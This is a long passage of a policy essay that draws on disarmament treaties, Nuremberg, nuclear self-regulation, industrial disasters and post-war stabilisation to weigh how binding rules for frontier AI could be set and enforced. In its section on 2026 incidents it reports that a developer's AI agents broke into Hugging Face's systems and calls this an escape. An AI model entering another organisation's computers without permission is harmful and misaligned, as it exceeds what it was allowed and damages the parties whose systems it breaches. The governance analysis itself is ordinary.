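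The UN General Assembly unanimously affirmed the principles of the Nuremberg charter and judgment in December 1946, according to Nuremberg Municipal Museums' *Birth of international criminal law*. The International Law Commission's *Principles of International Law Recognized in the Charter of the Nürnberg Tribunal* (1950) set them out, including the rule that heads of state are personally responsible for international crimes. But governments created no further international criminal tribunal until the 1990s, and the International Criminal Court could not try anyone for aggression until 2018. By then the objection about retroactivity had largely disappeared, because the law existed in advance, but it was difficult to arrest suspects whose governments had not surrendered.

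### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, which then had the world's only atomic bombs, proposed giving an international authority control over atomic energy. Bernard Baruch presented the plan to a new UN commission. The authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mining to the production of bomb material, and would license and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

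The plan's approach to verification came from an earlier American report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. Only the international authority would be allowed to run uranium plants, so any national plant would be a breach, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would still need to find the plant, but they would not have to prove what it was for, as they would if countries could run their own plants for peaceful purposes.

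Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, countered with a proposed treaty that would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require countries to destroy their stocks within three months of its taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own law. The Soviet Union was willing to discuss international control, but it would not give up its veto.

The two governments disagreed about whether controls or disarmament should come first, and each wanted the other to take the larger initial risk. Under the American plan, the authority would have begun its work first, and the United States would have given up its bombs only when the controls were in place. Soviet leaders would have had to show foreign inspectors their mines and factories and trust the Americans to disarm later. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs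 before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building its own.

Negotiators can sometimes solve this problem by dividing an exchange into small steps. If two parties exchange concessions worth $100 million in ten equal stages, neither risks more than $10 million at a time. This is difficult with atomic bombs, because a country gains a great deal by secretly keeping even a few, and nobody can hand back the knowledge needed to make one.

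The commission approved a version of the American plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement. A better sequence might not have saved it, because Stalin had already ordered an urgent programme to build a bomb and many Americans expected their monopoly to last for years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

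Governments later agreed on narrower rules. They created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 and signed the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 1968 (Vermeer, 2024, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*). Dozens of countries have had the ability to make or acquire nuclear weapons, but only ten have done so. That is a considerable success, though the treaty came more than twenty years after Baruch's speech and let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons.

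### Resolution 687 and Iraq

A US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991 but did not occupy Iraq. Tanner explains that a full occupation would have gone beyond the UN's authorisation for the war and alarmed other Arab states. Inspection therefore became a substitute for conquest, as it had been in Germany.

On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which set the terms of a ceasefire with Iraq. Iraq had to accept the destruction of its chemical and biological weapons and of ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. It had 15 days to declare what it possessed. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, handled the rest. The Council kept its 1990 trade embargo in place and promised to end the ban on Iraqi exports once it agreed that Iraq had met its weapons obligations.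 Iraq had just lost the war and accepted the terms within days.

The inspectors achieved a lot despite Iraqi obstruction. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents. In September 1991 Iraqi forces surrounded a team in a Baghdad car park for four days after the inspectors found documents on the nuclear programme and refused to give them back. Iraq also denied having made biological weapons until 1995, when UNSCOM's evidence and the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law forced it to disclose much more.

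#### A disarmed country that could not prove it

In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed many of its undeclared weapons without keeping adequate records. It then had fewer weapons than inspectors suspected but no good way to show it. Since it had lied so often, the inspectors had little reason to believe its later denials.

The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and returned in November 2002. They had found no stockpiles when the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, claiming that Iraq still had banned weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It found some old chemical shells but no militarily significant stocks. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to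 be able to resume weapons programmes once sanctions ended.

Inspections and sanctions had therefore disarmed Iraq more successfully than almost anyone believed at the time. But in March 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. If the embargo would continue either way, Iraq had little reason to cooperate openly and open its files.

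The deterrence condition set out earlier assumed that only violators pay the penalty. Suppose instead that a party that complies still has a chance *u* of suffering it. Breaking the rule brings in *G* and costs *pF* on average, while keeping it costs *uF*. The party has no financial reason to break the rule when

(*p* − *u*) × *F* ≥ *G*

If violators face the penalty 90% of the time and compliers never do, the penalty must be at least 1.1 times the gain from a breach to deter violations. If compliers also face it 80% of the time, it must be at least ten times the gain. If both face it equally often, no penalty is large enough. A regulator can weaken its rule by refusing to believe good evidence of compliance, and a company that runs its safety tests without keeping records may get no credit for them.

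The embargo also did most of its harm to ordinary Iraqis, who had no say in the weapons programmes. From late 1996 the UN let Iraq export oil to pay for food and medicine. The Nuremberg trials had punished individual leaders rather than the population, but only after the Allies had captured most of those leaders.

### Which features recur?

| Case | Authority | Checking | Cost of a breach | Duration |
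|---|---|---|---|---|
| German disarmament | Military victory | Inspectors with access to the whole country | Occupation, or a longer one | Inspections ended in 1927; open violation from 1935 |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Consent of five naval powers | Exchange of information | Other powers could resume building | 1923–1936 |
| Nuremberg | Germany's surrender and an agreement among four Allies | Criminal trial | Prison or death | Principles still recognised, but rarely enforced |
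| Baruch Plan | Proposed treaty | International ownership and inspection | Punishment without a veto | Never took effect |
| Resolution 687 | Security Council, after a military victory | UN and IAEA inspectors | Trade embargo, later air strikes and invasion | 1991–2003 |

Five famous cases suggest where such rules tend to weaken, though they can't show how often the rules succeed. One recurring problem is that detecting a breach is of little use if nobody acts on it. The probability *p* in the deterrence condition depends on both detection and response. If inspectors detect 90% of breaches but governments respond to only 10% of those, *p* is 9%, and the penalty must be about eleven times the gain. By 1926 the Allies had good evidence of German violations but wanted better relations with Germany. Tanner concludes that the success of coercive disarmament depends on the international situation.

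Rules also worked best on things that inspectors could count, and the parties then competed in whatever the rules left out. The naval powers turned from battleships to cruisers. Limited to 10,000 tons per armoured ship, German designers produced fast "pocket battleships" with unusually heavy guns. California's threshold of 10^26 computing operations has a similar weakness, because a developer that learns to get more capability from each operation can build a dangerous model below it. The Washington treaty partly provided for this problem by requiring a conference after eight years to consider technical changes.

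How a rule ends also matters. Tanner notes that termination was a weak point of disarmament after both world wars and in Iraq, especially where the victors planned long-term monitoring. The Allies disagreed about when Germany had done enough, and Security Council members had the same disagreement about Iraq. The Washington treaty's clear exit terms made it easy for Japan to leave lawfully. An AI rule could avoid both problems by listing the evidence that would end a restriction and requiring long notice before anyone withdrew.

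### Where the comparison with companies fails

The Allies could make Germany accept inspectors because they had defeated its army and held part of its territory. Governments have no such victory over frontier AI developers, and those that might regulate the developers also want their products. But a government needs much less force to control a company in its own country than to control a foreign state. Police can enter an office with a warrant, and a court can freeze a bank account. If a government has these powers and the will to use them, the failures under the Treaty of Versailles and in Iraq are not good evidence that it would fail with a company.

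A company can also escape rules in ways that a state can't, by moving staff abroad, selling a model to another firm, or closing and letting its researchers start again elsewhere. Greenspon (2020), in *Learning from the past for designing AI global governance systems*, observes that multinational companies put AI research units in many countries, wherever the talent is. Drawing on institutions such as the Bretton Woods monetary system, Greenspon concludes that a successful global system for AI would need to offer real benefits as well as enforcement. The Washington treaty gave Japan such a benefit by limiting Pacific bases, whereas Resolution 687 offered Iraq one it came to doubt it would receive.

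Nuremberg is a poor model for punishing developers for what they have already done. The US Constitution bars Congress and the states from passing retroactive criminal laws, so legislators could not create a new AI crime and apply it to an earlier release. Civil courts can still judge past conduct under general duties that already applied, such as reasonable care. Nuremberg's rule on personal responsibility is easier to adopt. A statute could make executives personally liable for future breaches, so they could not treat every fine as a cost to shareholders.

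Destroying an AI model is also harder to verify than destroying a machine gun, because an inspector who watches a developer delete a model can't be sure that no copy exists. Vermeer argues that physical assets are much easier to govern than non-physical ones. In his view, a system like the one for nuclear technology may suit AI if AI poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that officials can monitor. Large data centres fit the last condition fairly well during training, but trained models do not, because people can copy them and run them elsewhere. A rule modelled on nuclear control would therefore have to take effect before or during training.

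Leicht expects most international rules on AI to follow a crisis, with heads of government negotiating late at night. He cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning, because its drafters ignored experts and gave in to public demand to punish Germany. Tanner blames the coercion itself less than the other countries' failure to disarm as well. If public anger was the main problem, governments should prepare their terms for AI before a disaster. If unequal disarmament was, a rule first imposed on one offending AI developer should soon apply to its competitors.

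Governments could do both. Leicht recommends preparing narrow proposals that leaders can adopt even if they reject the rest of a package. Hughes's 1921 speech is an encouraging precedent for preparation, because he arrived with the names of the ships each country should scrap, including his own country's.

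## How were binding rules set after industrial accidents and other shocks?

Peacetime disasters give some support to Leicht's expectation that most international rules on AI will follow a crisis. A reactor accident or an oil spill can lead companies and legislators to accept rules they had resisted for years. But some disasters changed little, and a few prompted reforms that made the next disaster worse.

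### Why a shock can open the way to new rules

Political scientists call such a shock a focusing event. Thomas Birkland defines it as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or reveals that worse harm is possible, and that the public learns of at about the same time as officials. Companies and officials therefore have little time to prepare an account before others start asking questions.

*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents. Most changed which issues dominated debate in their field, and they could also lead interest groups to mobilise. Groups often tried to widen the issue or contain it. After a tanker runs aground, for example, environmentalists might blame the whole oil industry while the shipping company blames one captain.

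A place on the agenda is not yet a rule. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the British institute Chatham House, name four factors that affect whether a crisis leads to effective rules:

- **Framing:** people see the event as a shared threat and not as an isolated failure.
- **Legitimate authority:** somebody whom others accept can decide quickly, without the usual vetoes.
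- **Existing channels:** laws, forums or emergency procedures are already there to turn a decision into action.
- **Aligned incentives:** enough of the important parties want the reform to last after public attention has moved on.

These factors are plausible, but they are easier to recognise afterwards than to measure in advance. For example, an authority looks legitimate once others have obeyed it. Because the paper draws the factors from three case studies, they are more useful as a checklist for preparation than for predicting the next crisis.

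### How nuclear operators came to police each other

On 28 March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission recommended strict government standards and told the nuclear industry to also set and police its own. That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose board consists mainly of nuclear companies' chief executives.

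*Hostages of Each Other*, by Rees, found that self-regulation in the nuclear industry was surprisingly successful, even though an inspector that answers to the companies it inspects looks too weak to bind them. The book's title suggests that self-regulation worked because, after Three Mile Island, each company knew that an accident at another company's plant could ruin it too.

Suppose another meltdown would cost each of 26 companies $1 billion, and one of them could spend $50 million to cut the chance of a meltdown by one percentage point. That company would save itself an expected $10 million, so it would not spend the money on its own. The other 25 would save an expected $250 million between them, so they have a strong reason to make it spend.

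In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described how nuclear companies put pressure on each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and it wanted oil companies to create a similar body. About 20 people inspect each nuclear site every two years. A third are permanent INPO staff, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third come from other companies for that inspection only. They spend two weeks at the plant and several more weeks preparing for the inspection and writing up their findings. INPO matches industry salaries, so its inspectors understand reactors as well as the people they are checking.

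INPO then grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathers the chief executives in a private room and reads out every grade. An executive whose plant scored 4 has to explain why on the spot. At dinner, in front of everyone, INPO congratulates the plants that scored 1, but it keeps the other grades confidential.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the companies own jointly, also charges lower premiums for sites with good grades. It requires companies to be active members of INPO or show that they have equivalent oversight. When the National Commission reported, no company had ever left INPO.

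The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down, backs this system. INPO meets the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants. No statute requires a company to join INPO, but a member that ignored its peers could lose its insurance and its permission to operate. The company could not cancel either penalty by itself, so membership is a binding commitment in the sense used here.

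### The Peach Bottom shutdown

Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, became the standard example of INPO's power. In December 1984, INPO told executives at the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, that performance was declining. A year later it gave the plant the lowest grade, 5, and in late 1986 it raised the grade only to 4. Managers were defensive, and the underlying problems continued.

According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), the agency learned on 24 March 1987 that operators had been sleeping in the control room. A week later it ordered the one reactor still running to shut down within 36 hours. The National Commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting this order. But INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote at the time that the information came from six General Electric engineers. Philadelphia Electric had hired them to make the operators more professional. They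 complained to its managers without success and then went to the NRC. Peer inspection had found serious problems at the plant more than two years earlier, but the NRC ordered the shutdown only after the engineers came forward.

INPO had more influence on what happened next. Philadelphia Electric's recovery plan blamed the problem on bad operators at one plant. An industry panel that INPO had assembled objected, and INPO graded the plant 5 again. In January 1988 Pate wrote to a committee of the company's board that the operators' conduct was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He added that nobody at head office appeared to have been held accountable for it, and asked the company to send copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC. Austin, the company's president, sent it to the NRC on 29 January (Austin 1988). He resigned five days later, according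 to Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group.

The NRC allowed Peach Bottom to restart in 1989. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the shutdown's cost to the company at about $250 million, including its share of a $1.25 million fine. That fine was then the largest in the agency's history, but it made up at most 0.5% of the cost, so most of the penalty *F* came from the closure. A regulator that could halt a frontier developer's releases would have much more leverage than one that could only collect the $1 million SB 53 allows.

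### Would the same arrangement work for AI?

American reactors became more reliable and had far fewer emergency shutdowns in the decades after 1979. INPO probably contributed to this. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites MIT research from 1998 that modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. These benefits help explain why companies tolerate the inspections, since an INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

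INPO did not prevent every serious lapse. Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) recounts that safety problems built up at the Millstone plant in Connecticut because workers feared retaliation for reporting them. The NRC imposed a $2.1 million fine in 1997, nearly eighteen years after INPO was founded. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) concluded that the industry could not be trusted to regulate itself, and that the NRC lacked either the resources or the commitment to do the job. INPO's warnings carry weight partly because the NRC may act on them, so if the report was right about the NRC, INPO was weaker too.

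Frontier AI developers would be harder to organise. In 1979 most American electricity companies had a regional monopoly, so one could help another without losing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers, and each might gain business from the other's accident. They would share the harm from an accident only if the public or the government punished the whole industry for one company's failure. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, also has no equivalent of the insurer, and no agency licenses its members.

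Even INPO has gaps in its coverage of new companies. Camacho reports that every American company with a working nuclear plant is a member, but that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers, though several others were considering it. The NRC planned to reduce its inspections, partly on the grounds that the industry's safety culture was strong. That reasoning is risky if the newest companies are outside the system that sustains the culture.

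### Two fast conventions and one slow one

The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe. The Soviet government announced the accident only after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. Five months after the explosion, the IAEA's member states adopted two conventions. One requires a government to notify other countries promptly of an accident that could expose them to significant radiation. The other sets out how countries can request and provide help.

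Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the success partly to the IAEA, which gave governments somewhere to negotiate. The agency had also published non-binding guidelines on emergency help in 1984 and on sharing information in 1985, so the delegates had existing texts to work from.

Both conventions were also fairly easy for governments to accept. Neither set rules for how a country should build or run its reactors. A duty to report accidents requires little of a government until it has one, and every neighbouring country benefits from the duty.

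Governments did not adopt a treaty on that subject, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, until June 1994. It obliges each country to have a regulator, license its plants and give priority to safety, but it relies on peer review to make countries comply. Each government reports on how it meets its obligations, and the others question it at a review meeting, normally every three years, but there is no penalty for a bad review. The NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, prepared for the April 2026 meeting, describes the American system article by article and includes a part written by INPO.

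The process resembles INPO's inspections, but without the insurer or the power to close a plant. It can embarrass a government and help regulators learn from one another, but a country can still keep an old reactor running despite criticism. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 did little to strengthen the treaty. Switzerland proposed an amendment requiring countries to upgrade existing plants, but the parties could not agree on it and in 2015 adopted a legally non-binding declaration of principles instead.

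### WannaCry and COVID-19

In May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day and demanded a ransom to unlock them. In Britain it disrupted more than a third of National Health Service trusts and cost the health service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. An independent researcher stopped the attack on the first evening by registering a web address that the program used.

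Wilkinson and colleagues count Britain's response to the WannaCry attack as a success for domestic reform. The new National Cyber Security Centre had enough technical credibility to coordinate the response, and the government afterwards centralised its handling of such attacks. Little changed internationally because no institution had jurisdiction. They also say the attack clarified that states should not target services such as hospitals. This claim is weaker, because UN experts had already agreed on norms for cyberspace in 2015, and the next group of experts failed to agree on a report in June 2017, a month after WannaCry.

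COVID-19 was a much larger shock, with more than seven million officially recorded deaths. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency in January 2020, but it could not make governments follow its advice, and they adopted very different policies. Disputes over where the virus came from and whose experts to trust made agreement harder. Governments did not adopt a Pandemic Agreement until May 2025, and Wilkinson and colleagues find that provisions on vaccine sharing and funding are either missing from it or non-binding.

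The verdict that the pandemic produced little or no lasting international structure is somewhat harsh. In 2024 governments amended the binding International Health Regulations to add a new, higher level of alert. Even so, a small technical attack on a sector with respected experts led to faster reform, at least in one country, than a disaster that killed millions. The size of a shock therefore does not reliably predict the rules that follow it.

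### Do crises produce good rules?

Famous examples can make crises seem more likely to lead to strong rules than they are. Suppose that 20 disasters of similar size occur and five of them lead to strong rules. A historian who traces those five rules back to their origins will find a disaster behind each one, and may conclude that disasters nearly always lead to strong rules, when only 25% did. Wilkinson and colleagues partly avoid this mistake by including COVID-19 and by acknowledging that climate change has so far produced inadequate commitments, but three chosen cases can't show how often a crisis leads to reform.

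Good rules can also come without a sudden disaster. The paper's example of useful preparation is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigeration. American officials had drafted a version years before, and governments adopted it once enough of them agreed.

When a crisis does lead to reform, politicians may learn the wrong lesson. Birkland's *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* describes how Congress responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 by moving the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) into a new security department, although the emergency response in New York and at the Pentagon had been fairly good. The clearer failures were in intelligence and immigration control, but the FBI and CIA, unlike FEMA, were powerful enough to stay out of the department. FEMA then paid more attention to terrorism and less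 to floods and storms, and it performed badly when Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans in 2005. Birkland allows that FEMA's decline had begun before the attacks and that Katrina might have overwhelmed even a better agency, so the reorganisation was probably only one cause of the failure.

Rules made quickly can still work. When the submarine USS *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the US Navy created a new safety system, SUBSAFE, within 54 days. It requires inspectors to certify a submarine's design, materials and construction, and separates the people who enforce safety from those responsible for cost and schedule. The National Commission reports that the navy had previously lost a submarine outside combat about every three years, and that by 2011 it had lost none with SUBSAFE certification. The navy had investigated the accident and already commanded everyone who had to obey,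 whereas Congress in 2002 had no comparable diagnosis or control.

Lessons from an accident can also be applied too narrowly. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in 1989, Congress passed a strong law on tankers and spill response. But the National Commission found that companies and regulators did too little to apply the lessons to deepwater drilling. The industry also largely forgot its promise to fund research on cleaning up spills. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig caused a larger spill.

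### Have the AI incidents of 2026 been such a shock?

OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face only partly fits Birkland's definition. The attack was sudden and suggested that worse harm was possible, but the company knew about it before the public did and could decide how to present it. The disclosure still had much of the effect on the agenda that Birkland describes. Leaders of competing developers called for restraint, officials opened investigations and campaign groups went to court.

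The rules adopted since then are much weaker. Breaking the White House accord or missing its December deadlines carries no legal penalty. California's lawsuit could lead to binding orders, but only against OpenAI and under old law. By early December Congress had not passed a statute in response.

| Shock | Response | Time taken | Main source of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of USS *Thresher*, 1963 | SUBSAFE | 54 days | Navy command |
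| Three Mile Island, 1979 | INPO | Under 9 months | Peers, insurer and NRC |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Conventions on notification and assistance | 5 months | Treaty duties without penalties |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Convention on Nuclear Safety | 8 years | Peer review |
| *Exxon Valdez*, 1989 | Oil Pollution Act | 17 months | Federal statute |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Pandemic Agreement | Over 5 years | Treaty duties, many of them weak |
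| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | White House accord | 10 weeks | None in law |

It is too soon to conclude that the shock has failed to produce binding rules. Less than five months passed between the disclosure and early December, and Congress took more than three times as long to pass a law after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. But two of Chatham House's four factors look unfavourable. People can still frame the attack as one company's mistake, since it injured nobody and hit one platform. The incentives of competing developers also remain poorly aligned, as their refusal to accept penalties in the accord suggests. Existing channels for a response were better than the paper might have predicted, because attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission could begin work without a new law.

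### Preparing for the next crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a crisis tends to speed up existing institutions and rarely creates new ones. So they want governments to draft treaties now, in modules that negotiators can match to whatever happens. The drafts would include red lines, which are agreed descriptions of unacceptable risk that would trigger a particular response. If governments had agreed in advance that no AI system may enter another organisation's computers without permission, the July attack could have triggered a joint investigation without any argument about whether it was serious enough.

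They also propose giving government AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, creating expert teams that can work across borders, and opening private lines of communication between rival governments. Developers would build shutdown mechanisms and share information about failures. Governments would rehearse crises and prepare to investigate their causes jointly, because disputes over the origin of COVID-19 were so damaging.

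Some of these proposals would be hard to carry out. A shutdown switch would not reach copies of a model outside the developer's control. The safety institutes would need far more money. Britain gave its institute £100 million over two years, which the paper says is less than a major developer spends in a week. Emergency powers are also open to abuse, as the secret criteria behind the federal government's interventions in 2026 showed. The paper proposes limiting these powers with triggers defined in advance, judicial oversight and strict transparency.

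A more basic objection is that a rule adopted after the first crisis can't prevent it. A pandemic engineered with a model's help might kill millions before treaty negotiations began, and the surviving governments might be too busy or too hostile to cooperate. Legislators can apply Learned Hand's test for negligence, which weighs the burden of a precaution against the expected loss it would prevent. By that test, even a burdensome rule is worth adopting if it prevents a larger expected loss.

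Wilkinson and colleagues accept much of this. They call their approach "explicitly second-best" and would prefer governments to agree before a crisis, but they think rivalry between the United States and China makes that nearly impossible. This is a better reason to delay a global treaty than to delay national laws, which need no foreign consent. Wildeford's warning that hasty rules can last for decades applies more to limits on what companies may build than to duties to report what went wrong. After Chernobyl, governments accepted reporting duties within months but argued about reactor safety for years. Legislators could similarly require reports of AI near misses now, including escapes like the Hugging Face attack, which SB 53 did not cover, while they draft the more restrictive rules.

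## Should economic and institutional stabilisation come before enforceable rules?

Governments rarely have the money and attention to stabilise the economy, stabilise institutions and introduce enforceable duties all at once, so they have to decide on a sequence. Economic stabilisation means restoring credit, currency, production or investment after a shock. Institutional stabilisation means building or restoring the bodies that make, check and enforce rules. Legislators make a sequencing decision when they require reports of near misses now and leave stricter limits for later.

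One argument for putting stabilisation first is that a bankrupt company can't pay for safeguards, and a government that can't pay its inspectors won't catch anyone who breaks the rules. If officials announce a duty that nobody can meet or enforce, people learn that they can ignore it.

The opposing argument is that governments should set binding duties before giving help. A party in trouble will accept duties it would refuse in better times. A government that helps first gives away its leverage, and the recipient may then refuse to agree to anything.

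### Institutions before competition

*At War's End* (Paris, 2004) made an influential case for building institutions early. Between 1989 and 1999, international organisations launched fourteen major missions to countries that had recently had civil wars, and all fourteen tried to create a democracy with a market economy as quickly as possible. When Paris wrote, large-scale fighting had resumed in only three of the countries: Angola, Rwanda and Liberia. But in several others, quick elections and market reforms had increased tensions or recreated conditions that had led to violence before. Elections and markets make people compete, and these countries lacked institutions that could keep the competition peaceful.

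Paris therefore proposed "Institutionalization Before Liberalization", in which peacebuilders would set up basic institutions immediately, delay elections and market reforms until those institutions could cope, and then introduce the reforms gradually. This would probably take longer and cost more, but Paris thought that a new war would be worse. He cites an estimate that a typical country emerging from civil war has a 44% chance of returning to it within five years.

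This argument only partly supports stabilising first, because Paris wants to delay competition, not rules, and the institutions he would build first include those that enforce rules. For an industry, the nearest equivalent would be to create a regulator before letting companies compete freely, which is very different from rescuing the companies and regulating them later. Paris also warns that lessons from civil wars do not automatically apply even to missions that follow a foreign invasion.

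Other scholars have called this whole style of peacebuilding destructive or illegitimate. In *Saving liberal peacebuilding*, Paris accepts much of the criticism but considers many of the attacks exaggerated.

### A guarantor for the dangerous period

Institutions take time to build, and someone has to enforce the rules in the meantime. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, studied this problem in 41 civil wars between 1940 and 1990. A peace settlement usually requires rebels to give up their weapons before the country has a police force or court they can trust. The government could then attack them, so they may keep fighting even if they like the terms. An outside power can solve this by promising to protect both sides until the new institutions work.

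Walter found that all six wars with such a guarantee ended in a successful settlement, compared with two of the 35 without one. In Zimbabwe in 1979, for example, the rebels signed only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth troops and keep them there until a new government was in place. In Laos, outside forces left after the 1973 ceasefire and fighting soon resumed.

These figures make guarantees look more effective than they probably are. Only 17 of the 41 wars had any formal peace negotiations, so a fairer comparison is six out of six with guarantees against two out of eleven without. Walter also counted a massive military intervention as a guarantee if it brought peace, so the outcome partly determined the category. And the successes include Lebanon's 1976 agreement, although historians usually date the end of that war to 1990. Still, *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping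 and Peace* (Walter, Howard and Fortna, 2020) reviewed many later studies and again found a strong link between peacekeepers and peace.

In Walter's account, a guarantor is credible only if it has its own interest in the settlement, has enough force to punish either side and shows that it is willing to act. Stationing troops in advance shows that willingness better than promising to send them. A country with strong power-sharing arrangements can manage with a weaker guarantor. Sudan's 1972 peace lasted eleven years, although the Ethiopian emperor offered little more than a personal promise. The settlement gave the south its own regional government and half the places in the army's southern command.

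Walter's theory therefore suggests that enforcement can begin before local institutions are ready, if someone else supplies it at first.

### Bargaining over a deal that someone can enforce

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models agreements between states in two phases. The states first bargain over which deal to adopt, and each may hold out for better terms. They then have to enforce the deal, and each is tempted to cheat. Expectations about enforcement affect the bargaining. If neither side thinks anyone could enforce a deal, they have no reason to negotiate seriously, and one may sign a deal it does not intend to obey.

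Patience makes enforcement easier, as in the repeated game described earlier. But it also gives each side a reason to hold out longer for a better deal. In Fearon's model, when both possible deals are enforceable and the parties don't agree at once, halving the rate at which they discount the future doubles the expected delay before they agree.

The model also shows how relief could affect enforcement. Let *a* be what a party earns each year while it cheats undetected, *z* what it earns by keeping the deal, and *c* what it loses each year without cooperation. Let *r* be its discount rate, which is higher for an impatient party. It will keep the deal only if the delay before others detect and punish cheating is no longer than

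(1/*r*) × ln[(*a* + *c*)/(*a* − *z*)]

Suppose that *a* is 2, *z* is 0.2 and *r* is 10% a year. If the party would lose 0.5 a year without cooperation, it will keep the deal as long as others would catch and punish cheating within about 3.3 years. If relief reduces that loss to zero, they must do so within just over a year.

Fearon considers a state more powerful when it loses less from having no agreement, and finds that such a state is less willing to abide by a deal that disadvantages it. He was not writing about relief, but early relief can put a party in that position, which is a good reason not to give it unconditionally. Some institutional stabilisation may still have to come before serious bargaining, because no amount of leverage will produce a useful deal if nobody can monitor it.

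### Paying for compliance in stages

A government can combine help with duties by paying in instalments. Suppose it offers relief worth 100 in return for four stages of reform, each costing the recipient 20. The government can't force the recipient to complete any of them.

| Payment schedule | Stages the recipient has reason to complete | Recipient's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at the start | None | 100 |
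| 25 after each stage | All four | 20 |
| 25 at the start, then 25 after each of the first three stages | Three | 40 |
| 25 at the start, then 25 after each stage | All four | 45 |

If the government pays everything up front, complying costs the recipient 80 and brings no further payment. If it pays 25 after each stage, the recipient makes a net gain of 5 by completing the next one, however much it has already received.

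A recipient in collapse may be unable to raise the first 20, as expected under the stabilise-first argument. The government can then pay 25 in advance, but if it deducts that from the final instalment, the recipient gets nothing for completing the last stage. To get all four stages completed, the government must still pay the final instalment in full, which brings its total spending to 125.

Staged payment can also fail because of the payer. Once the recipient has spent 20 on a stage, the government could save 25 by refusing to pay, so the recipient may want an independent body to hold the money and decide when to release it. The government may instead be unable to refuse. If the recipient's collapse would cost the government 60, the recipient can skip a stage and still expect the 25.

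Duties that continue after the final payment need a penalty that stays in force. If the reforms include inspections that cost the recipient 4 a year, it could save that amount by stopping them after the fourth and final payment. With a 50% chance of detection, the penalty must be at least 8 a year to remove that gain.

### The Ruhr, the Dawes Plan and Locarno

France and Belgium used pressure before relief when they occupied the Ruhr in 1923. *Locarno 1925*, a British Foreign Office history, concludes that military force alone could not extract reparations, and that the occupiers risked diplomatic isolation and a run on their own currencies. But by late summer France had broken German resistance. Hyperinflation and the danger of Germany breaking apart made its new leader, Gustav Stresemann, willing to accept an expert inquiry into reparations.

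*The Dawes Report* (1924), reproduced by German History in Documents and Images, accepted part of the case for stabilising first. The committee, led by the American Charles Dawes, found no way to stabilise Germany's budget and currency permanently while foreign powers restricted its economic rights over part of its territory. It therefore assumed that Germany would recover its economic unity. But the committee rejected letting Germany meet all its domestic needs first and pay reparations only from what was left.

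Under the plan, Germany's payments would rise gradually from 1 billion to 2.5 billion gold marks a year. German companies, for example, would owe 5 billion gold marks in bonds. They would pay nothing in the first year, 125 million marks in the second (2.5% interest), 250 million in the third (5% interest), and 300 million a year after that (5% interest plus 1% towards the debt itself). The committee also wanted an automatic or impartial method for raising Germany's payments as it grew richer, to avoid a new argument about how much it could afford.

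The relief included a loan of 800 million marks. The reform put the central bank under an international council, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Dawes Plan*. The encyclopedia article *Dawes Plan* reports that France agreed to leave the Ruhr within a year and not to impose sanctions on its own again.

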